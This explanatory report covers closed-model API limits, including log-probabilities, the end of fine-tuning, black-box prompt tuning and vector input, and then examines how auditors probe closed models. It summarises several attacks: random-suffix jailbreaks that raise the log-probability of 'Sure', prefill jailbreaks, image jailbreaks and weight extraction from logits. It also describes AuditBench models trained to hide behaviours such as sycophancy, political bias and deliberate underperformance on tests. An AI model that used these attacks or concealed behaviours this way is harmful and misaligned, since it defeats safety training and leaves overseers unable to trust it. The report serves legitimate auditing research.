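OpenAI's support for log-probabilities changed several times before GPT-6 Astra. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, tested which models returned them. The table combines their results with the default effort levels in OpenAI's documentation. "None" means the model answers without reasoning first.

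| Model | Default effort | Log-probability of the chosen token | Log-probabilities of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Medium | Error | Error |
| GPT-5.1 | None | Returned | Returned for up to five tokens |
| GPT-5.2 | None | Returned | Server error for two or more |
| GPT-5.4 | None | Returned | Server error for two or more, later fixed |
| GPT-6 Astra | "None" not available | Not supported | Not supported |

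GPT-5's error message said that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". The later models returned logprobs when users set the reasoning effort to "none" or apparently left it at that default. Temperature followed a similar pattern. According to a user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a custom temperature by default, while GPT-5.5, whose default effort is medium, does not.

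The tests don't fully establish the rule, because most were reported without the effort level. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, also returned log-probabilities in one test, but the user didn't give the effort level. Another developer asked OpenAI for a table showing which settings work at each effort level.

OpenAI still supports effort "none" on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It doesn't mention log-probabilities in the release notes for these models, so a customer who needs them would have to test whether the models return them.

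Reasoning also makes log-probabilities less informative. If a model first generates reasoning r and then an answer, the probability of answer B to question x is

p(B | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(B | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might generate. The API could only return the last factor, for the one r that the model happened to produce. Suppose that in six runs out of ten the reasoning leads to B, and the model then gives B a probability of 99%. In the other four it leads to C, and B gets 1%. The overall probability of B is about 60%, but any single run would show 99% or 1%. This is a problem for methods that use probabilities to score prompts, because small improvements get lost in the variation between runs.

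### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Fine-tuning let customers change a model's weights without ever seeing them. They uploaded examples, OpenAI trained the model, and the customer used the result through the API. OpenAI is closing the self-serve version in three steps:

- 7 May 2026: organisations that had never used fine-tuning could no longer start.
- 2 July 2026: organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create new ones.
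- 6 January 2027: the remaining customers can no longer create new ones.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base model. The last newly tunable models announced in the changelog were from the GPT-4.1 family, in 2025. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last date for new fine-tuning jobs, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

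A fine-tuned model is even less portable than a soft prompt, because the changes are spread through weights that the customer can't download. The customer still has the training data and can turn it into written instructions, include some of it as examples in a prompt, or use it as a test set for prompt search.

Users will need their own software to search for better prompts, though. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation platform and its stored, reusable prompts to end on 30 November 2026, and advised customers to move their prompts into their own code. Anthropic planned to retire its experimental services for generating and improving prompts in August. Both companies still accept prompts produced by outside tools such as GEPA.

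### Black-Box Tuning

Ordinary prompt tuning needs gradients, which neither company provides. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) showed how to find a soft prompt without them. The user sends vectors to the model, gets back the probabilities of the possible labels, and uses these to choose which vectors to try next.

The search is difficult because it covers so many values. For RoBERTa-large, Sun and colleagues used a prompt of 50 vectors with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 numbers. Their search method, CMA-ES, draws random candidates from a probability distribution and tracks how every pair of values varies together. For 51,200 values, that would take a table of about 2.6 billion entries.

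Sun and colleagues therefore search over a list z of only 500 numbers and expand it into a full prompt:

p = p₀ + Az

Here p₀ is a starting prompt and A is a matrix of 51,200 × 500 random numbers that stays fixed. The table that CMA-ES keeps now has just 250,000 entries. One round works like this:

1. Draw 20 lists z from the current cloud.
2. Expand each one into a full soft prompt.
3. Run the model with each prompt on the training examples and compute the loss from the label probabilities.
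4. Move the centre of the cloud towards the best lists, and stretch it in the directions that helped.

With a budget of 8,000 calls, this gives 400 rounds.

A random 500-dimensional slice of such a large space can contain a good prompt because many different prompts work well, although it would almost certainly miss any particular one. For example, suppose a prompt consists of three numbers and works whenever the first two add up to −3. Let p₀ be (0, 0, 0) and let A be the single random column (1, −2, 0.5). Every candidate has the form (z, −2z, 0.5z), so its first two numbers add up to −z. Setting z = 3 gives (3, −6, 1.5), which works. The search needed one number instead of three because there was only one condition to meet. More generally, if k linear conditions define the good prompts, a random slice with at least k dimensions will almost always contain one.

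With 16 labelled examples per class, Black-Box Tuning reached about 90% accuracy on film reviews, while gradient-trained soft prompts reached about 68%. Gradient descent had far more freedom to overfit so few examples, so the comparison doesn't show that random search is better when there is plenty of data.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept vector input or return label probabilities, and this method needs both. A user could replace the probabilities with the share of correct answers, but with 32 training examples that share can take only 33 values. Many candidates would tie, so the scores often wouldn't show which direction is better.

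### Methods that send only text

InstructZero, described by Chen, Chen and colleagues in 2023, gives vectors to an open model and only text to a closed one. In their experiments, the open model was Vicuna and the closed one was ChatGPT. The software picks a short list of numbers and expands it with a random matrix into a soft prompt for Vicuna. Vicuna receives this soft prompt with a few examples of the task and writes an instruction in plain English. ChatGPT then tries the instruction on test questions, and the software uses the score to choose the next numbers.

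The software chooses each trial by Bayesian optimisation, which estimates scores statistically from earlier trials. Such methods usually assume that nearby inputs have similar scores. But two distant soft prompts can make Vicuna write the same instruction, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the estimate to also account for how similar the resulting instructions are.

This method uses the soft prompt only in Vicuna. It resembles the two-model search on LAMA, but the target model itself chooses among the candidates, so the final instruction doesn't have to transfer from a different model.

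*DP-OPT* also learns a prompt on a local model and sends it to the closed model as text. To keep the training examples private, it uses no feedback from the closed model during the search, since testing prompts there would mean sending examples. The local model writes the prompt one token at a time. The software divides the private examples into groups, has the model propose the next token for each group, and adds random noise when it counts the proposals as votes. A word that appears in only one example is therefore unlikely to be chosen.

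InstructZero tests prompts on the target model but reveals the test questions to the provider. DP-OPT protects the training examples but relies entirely on the prompt transferring to the target model. Neither keeps later use private, because the customer still sends the provider every new question along with the finished prompt.

### Sending vectors to an open-weight model

The open-source server vLLM lets users of open-weight models send vectors through an API that otherwise works like OpenAI's, but the operator has to turn this option on. To combine a soft prompt with ordinary text, users can look up the text's embeddings in the public weights and send both in one array.

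vLLM's documentation warns that an array of the wrong shape can crash the server, and advises operators to enable the option only for trusted users. In November 2025 its developers disclosed a more serious flaw, CVE-2025-62164. The server unpacked submitted arrays without checking them properly, so a specially made file could corrupt its memory, crash it and possibly let an attacker run code. Version 0.11.1 fixed this.

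The flaw came from the file format and the missing checks. A service could instead accept a plain list of numbers, check its size and reject anything else. Vector input creates extra security work for a provider, but these incidents don't show that it is inherently unsafe.

### Why companies might keep their interfaces narrow

OpenAI and Anthropic explain few of these restrictions in their release notes and migration guides. Anthropic does give a reason for some of its limits on access to hidden reasoning. It never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5, and it blocks some requests under its terms, which prohibit reverse engineering and copying the model's outputs.

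Log-probabilities can also reveal parts of a model, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model computes its token scores as Wh, where W is a fixed matrix and h is a list of d numbers. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only d independent directions. The researchers found d by collecting many of these lists and counting the directions. They also recovered W for two small OpenAI models, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

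Attackers have used the removed features too. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, added a string to a harmful request and changed the string at random, keeping changes that raised the log-probability of an answer starting with "Sure". This got past the safety training of GPT-4o and many other models. Claude models didn't return log-probabilities, but the researchers could still jailbreak them by using prefill to write the beginning of a compliant answer. These results give both companies a reason to remove the features, although neither cites the results in its release notes.

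One possible reason for removing the sampling settings is watermarking, which marks generated text so that software can recognise it later. Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry its watermark if the customer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k. Removing the settings avoids this problem, but Anthropic did so in April, months before it announced the watermark for these models, so this may be only a side benefit.

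Always-on reasoning is one plausible reason for ending forced tool calls, since a forced call leaves the model less to decide. It can't be the only reason, because Claude Fable 5 always reasons and still accepts forced calls.

Neither company has explained why it doesn't accept vectors, so the further reasons given here are guesses. Providers run safety filters on requests, and a text filter can't check an array that matches no words. Checking the nearest tokens instead wouldn't help, as Khashabi and colleagues showed. Accepting arrays would also reveal the model's embedding dimension, which providers usually keep secret. And customers would have to retrain their soft prompts whenever a model shut down. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its shutdown for 11 December 2026.

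### Controls other than the prompt

Customers can also steer closed models through settings. Effort levels change how much a model reasons, and OpenAI has another setting for answer length. But a choice among five effort levels carries only about 2.3 bits of information, compared with about 15 bits for a single token from a vocabulary of 30,000. Customers can't use such a setting to tell a model how their company classifies its products.

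Unlike text prompts, output schemas can enforce a format. The provider's software blocks any token that would break it, so the answer fits the schema even if the prompt is badly written. But many of a schema's effects come through words. OpenAI's fields for a schema include a description that the model uses to decide how to respond, and tools have similar descriptions. Prompt search can optimise these descriptions too.

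Tuning remains available elsewhere. By 2025 Google offered it for some Gemini models on its cloud platform. In October 2025 the start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, which lets customers run their own training on open-weight models without owning the hardware. Customers who need weights or gradients may do better with Tinker than by looking for ways around a closed interface.

Images are an exception because a user can adjust their pixel values in small steps. A model that reads images converts them into vectors and processes these alongside the text embeddings. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, one image can take up to 4,784 token positions. A user could train an image on an open model, much like a soft prompt, then send it to a closed one. The provider's image encoder limits which vectors the user can produce, but the interface doesn't block such images.

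In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of transfer on more than 40 open models by training images to make models comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to train them, but almost never on others. The partial exceptions were very closely related models, such as different checkpoints from one training run. The task differs from ordinary prompt optimisation, but the result suggests that a numerical input often fails to transfer even when the target accepts it.

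### What vector input would make possible

The table shows which methods customers can now use on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and what would change if OpenAI and Anthropic accepted vectors but offered nothing else.

| Method | Possible now? | Possible with vector input? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning on the closed model | No | No, it also needs gradients |
| Black-Box Tuning | No | Yes, but with only a coarse score |
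| Copying a soft prompt from an open model | No | Yes, but it would usually fail |
| Converting a soft prompt by similarity search | No | No, it also needs the embedding table |
| POST | No | Only if the provider adapts the prompt |
| InstructZero, *DP-OPT* and GEPA | Yes | Yes, unchanged |

The closed interface makes little difference for soft prompts copied from open models, because most would fail anyway and the customer wouldn't know how many numbers each vector needs. It matters more for methods that search on the closed model itself, such as Black-Box Tuning, because they don't rely on transfer.

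How much customers lose without soft prompts is unclear. On Qwen3-VL-8B, soft prompts did better than the best text search. The gap could be smaller on stronger models that follow written instructions well, or larger on tasks that are hard to describe. Only the providers can currently run that comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

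## Auditing a closed model through text and an open substitute

Auditors outside OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limited interfaces as other customers, unless the company gives them more access. Many study an open-weight model instead and hope that what they learn also applies to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity*, the Meta study whose appendix contains the eleven-model prompt exchange, measures how well this works. It mainly tests whether auditors can use an open model, which it calls a surrogate, to find which parts of an input determine a closed model's answer.

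### One number from two log-probabilities

Most methods for examining a model's internal workings need its weights. The Meta researchers wanted a measurement that also works when an interface returns only a few log-probabilities. They used questions with a fixed set of answers, such as True and False, and calculated the log-odds by subtracting the log-probability of one answer from that of the other.

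The last layer of a model produces a vector z. The model scores each token t by taking the dot product of z with a fixed vector u_t, then subtracts the same number C from every score to get log-probabilities:

log P(t) = z · u_t − C

C depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary, so a user who sees only a few log-probabilities can't work it out. But it cancels in the difference:

log P(True) − log P(False) = z · (u_True − u_False)

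The log-odds therefore measure how far z extends in one fixed direction. Two log-probabilities give this value exactly, but they provide no information about z in other directions.

In an invented example, a model reads a passage and gives True a probability of 80% and False 10%. The log-odds are ln 8, or 2.08. After someone deletes one sentence from the passage, the probabilities are 50% and 40%, and the log-odds fall to 0.22. The drop of 1.86 is the sentence's attribution, which measures how much the sentence supported True.

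*Surrogate Fidelity* compares two models in both respects:

- Prediction fidelity is the r² between their log-odds on the same questions.
- Attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions, so it is high if deleting the same sentence moves both models' answers alike.

An r² of 0.4 means that a straight-line formula based on one model's numbers accounts for 40% of the variation in the other's.

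### Agreement on answers and on what drives them

The researchers tested the same eleven models, from four families, on four benchmarks. The main benchmark was BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 BoolQ prompts, for 27,516 deletions in all.

The paper leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families on the grounds that they give users no log-probabilities. Some GPT-5 models did return them, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 don't, so outsiders can't use this method on those two.

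For pairs of an open and a closed model on BoolQ, the median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.404. Across pairs, prediction fidelity ranged from 0.097 to 0.845 and attribution fidelity from 0.031 to 0.555. The comparison counts only five of the eleven models as open, so the closed group apparently includes three large Llama models that Meta ran through hosted interfaces. The medians for GPT and Gemini alone could differ.

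Random variation in the closed models' outputs explains little of the disagreement, because repeated measurements agreed with an r² of at least 0.913.

The prediction figure is inflated, however, because two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the answer is True and low log-odds when it is False. This alone produces a high r², even if their confidence varies in unrelated ways within each group. Across all pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718, but it fell to 0.498 among questions whose answer is True and 0.407 among those whose answer is False. Median attribution fidelity was moderate and hardly changed, at 0.451 overall, 0.428 for True and 0.429 for False. Most of the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity therefore comes from the models' agreement about which answer is right.

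An auditor may only need to know which sentence in a passage most influenced the model's answer. The researchers tested whether Qwen 2.5 14B could identify that sentence for GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time. Choosing at random would be right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time. On the other two thirds of prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its choice of sentence was reliable.

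### Attention patterns

Open models offer much more than log-probabilities, including attention weights, which determine how much each token's vector draws on those of the other tokens. These weights are often used to explain what a model does, but two models that give the same sentence a lot of attention may still use it differently.

The table gives medians from *Surrogate Fidelity*. The attention column compares open models with each other, and the last column shows how well an open model's attention predicts attributions in any of the models. ANLI and RACE have more than two answers, so their values in the first two columns use a different correlation measure and aren't directly comparable with those in the other rows.

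| Benchmark | Predictions | Attributions | Attention | Attention predicting attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, deleting words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| ANLI (three sets) | 0.443–0.531 | 0.265–0.308 | 0.948–0.950 | 0.011–0.016 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

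Attention patterns agreed closely, but they predicted almost nothing about which text affected the answer. Deleting text and measuring the change in log-odds, which doesn't require the weights, was more useful here than the measurements that require them. The researchers call this an "access–validity inversion".

The geometry suggests why models can look alike internally and still respond differently. Deleting a sentence changes z by some amount Δz, and with v = u_True − u_False, the attribution is

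Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(angle between Δz and v).

Among open models, the size of the change agreed well on BoolQ (0.843), but the cosine did not (0.201). Suppose a deletion moves z by 10 units in two hypothetical models, and v has length 1 in both. If the cosine is 0.3 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the log-odds change by 3 and −1 respectively, so the same deletion weakens one model's answer and strengthens the other's.

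These results cover questions with a few fixed answers, and deletion is only one way to change an input. They also don't rule out other uses of the weights, because attention is only one of the internal signals an auditor could examine.

### What a failed prompt says about the closed model

An auditor may also use the surrogate to search for a prompt that brings out a suspected behaviour, then try the prompt on the closed model. If the behaviour appears, the prompt's origin doesn't matter, because the closed model produced that output for that input and others can check it. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the closed model may lack it, or the prompt may not have transferred.

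Let q be the probability, before the test, that the closed model has the behaviour. Let t be the probability that the prompt triggers it if it is there, and assume that the prompt never triggers it otherwise. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the behaviour is

q(1 − t) / (1 − qt).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a closed model steers shoppers towards its maker's products. If it does, a prompt that reliably exposes this behaviour in an open model has only a 30% chance of exposing it in the closed one. When the prompt fails, the auditor's estimate falls to about 15%. If the prompt had a 90% chance of exposing the behaviour, a failure would lower the estimate to about 2%.

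If ten borrowed prompts failed independently, the probability that all ten fail would be below 1%. But prompts learned on the same surrogate may all fail for the same reason, and in the worst case trying ten is no better than trying one.

The calculation depends on t, which auditors rarely know. The attribution fidelity of 0.404 measures responses to deleted sentences, not how often an optimised prompt transfers, so it can't be used for t. Estimating t requires trying borrowed prompts on models known to have the behaviour.

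*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. It also released versions of Qwen 3 14B with the same behaviours. A researcher could search for prompts that reveal the behaviours in the Qwen models, then count how many work on the matching Llama models. The result would be only an estimate of how often such prompts work on closed models, whose behaviours may have a different origin.

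### What text-only audits do well

An auditor who only sends text and reads the answers has black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any informative audit. Such access gives direct evidence about the system, whereas documents about a model's training only describe how the company made it.

Black-box audits also don't depend on how a model works inside, so an auditor can put the same questions to a Claude, a Gemini and a Qwen model and compare the answers, as Lesort and colleagues did with chess puzzles. This comparison would be difficult with methods tied to one model's layers. Other people can repeat the questions to check the results.

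A text-based audit also tests the kind of input that customers send. An auditor who can enter vectors directly might find some that trigger a harmful answer even though no text does. That finding could be an early sign of a problem, but it would exaggerate the immediate risk from a product that accepts only text.

### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that queries are useful but argue that they miss too much. Their main point is that queries can reveal a failure but can't establish that there are none, because nobody can try every input. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss unusual triggers.

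They also see problems with interpreting the answers. A company that knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. A black-box auditor often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't resolve this, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

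White-box access lets auditors see and use everything in a model, including its weights, internal values and gradients. They could run a gradient-guided search like AutoPrompt on the closed model itself instead of transferring prompts from another model, which would rule out transfer as the reason a prompt failed. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were strings found on open models. These are usually strings that no person would think to type, so an auditor who relies on human-written questions would probably never find them.

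White-box access also allows other tests. Fine-tuning on a few examples can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. "Latent space" attacks change the model's internal vectors directly and may reveal failures that are hard to reach through text. A soft prompt is similar but changes only the vectors that enter the first layer.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can compare example answers. With access to the model's internal values, the auditor could also train a classifier to detect from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This would be stronger evidence than a set of unbiased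 answers, though its strength depends on how good the classifier is.

Grey-box access falls between these two levels and reveals some internal information. Casper and colleagues count token probabilities as part of that information, so by their definition the log-odds method needs grey-box access, even though *Surrogate Fidelity* calls the method black-box.

### Black-box and white-box tools on AuditBench

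Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds of tools on their 56 models. They gave each set of tools to an investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 instructed to find the hidden behaviour. The agent questioned the model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent had 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

None of the models readily admitted to its behaviour. Half had learned it from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All then received a weaker or stronger form of training against admitting it.

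| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the answer, generating user messages, or continuing plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

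The best results came from tools that don't use the model's internal values. Giving the agent these tools made little difference at first, because it seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where it could have used plain-text continuation, it never tried it. Performance improved when a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The agent sometimes followed false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

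Individual cases varied much more than the averages. One model opposed AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal values into more interpretable features, and in 15 with the best black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Having the model generate user messages helped to uncover this, because it kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic, but no white-box tool helped.

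This result seriously challenges the idea that deeper access automatically leads to better audits, but it compares tools rather than levels of access. An auditor with the weights can use every tool in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning or gradient-guided prompt search, two of the methods that Casper and colleagues emphasise. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the white-box tools.

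The results also don't show that today's commercial interfaces are sufficient. The three best tools all need more than ordinary chat. One supplies the start of the model's answer, which Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't allow. The other two change or omit the formatting that marks who is speaking, which a chat interface normally adds by itself. An outside auditor of Opus 5.5 is therefore in a position closest to that of the agent with no extra tools, which succeeded 35.5% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test a helper model that writes only ordinary chat messages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain with one.

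The benchmark also shows that a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. All 56 models had one, but the agent missed it in almost two thirds of runs with ordinary chat and in 42% of runs with the best tool. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

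### Secrecy and supervised access

Companies refuse deeper access mainly because leaked weights or methods could help competitors and people who want to misuse a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work, and describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can have deeper access without taking the model away. They propose three kinds of safeguard, which could be combined:

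- Technical: auditors run their tests through a special research interface, and the weights stay on the company's servers. They could also develop the tests on a mock model first, then submit them to run on the real one.
- Physical: auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- Legal: contracts and professional rules bind auditors to secrecy and independence, as in financial auditing.

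A research interface could accept vectors or return gradients without letting anyone download the weights. But its designers would have to be careful about what it returns, because some outputs let auditors reconstruct parts of the model, as Carlini and colleagues did with token scores. Casper and colleagues suggest letting companies object to specific requests and having someone else decide. They consider how to design an interface that is flexible and secure enough an open problem.

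They also point out that AI companies already trust their employees with these secrets, even though they regularly hire one another's staff. Auditors under strict rules may pose no greater risk. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes such rules for its own staff. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation.

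### What auditors can get in 2026

Some auditors already have more access than customers do. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks inside AI companies. METR could also read the models' raw reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't normally show customers. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had ten working days of API access with visible reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview.

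METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further, though it aimed to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not to find hidden behaviours in a model. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's list includes neither weights nor vector input, and he notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

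Casper and colleagues would call most of this "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company develops and uses its models. Auditors can use it to answer questions they couldn't answer by prompting a model, such as how quickly a company's models are improving. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

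In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Sizov (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to redact certain kinds of information, including details of model architecture. Neither account specifies whether the tools let the researchers use the weights or submit vectors. If METR did train a soft prompt on Claude, it might have to leave the embedding dimension out of its report.

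These arrangements depend on the companies' agreement, but the European Commission can demand access under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check whether a provider is complying with the law when the available information isn't sufficient. It can appoint independent experts, request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and fine providers that refuse.

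The article doesn't mention weights, but the more detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission request access to model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can also request the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. Access can match that of the provider's own employees, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and be independent of the provider.

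The regulation doesn't name vector input, but evaluators with the weights could insert any vectors they liked. For evaluators without the weights, a power to modify the system's state might cover vector input, though the wording leaves this open. In either case, the Commission must first issue a decision that specifies the technical means and conditions of access, and the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.
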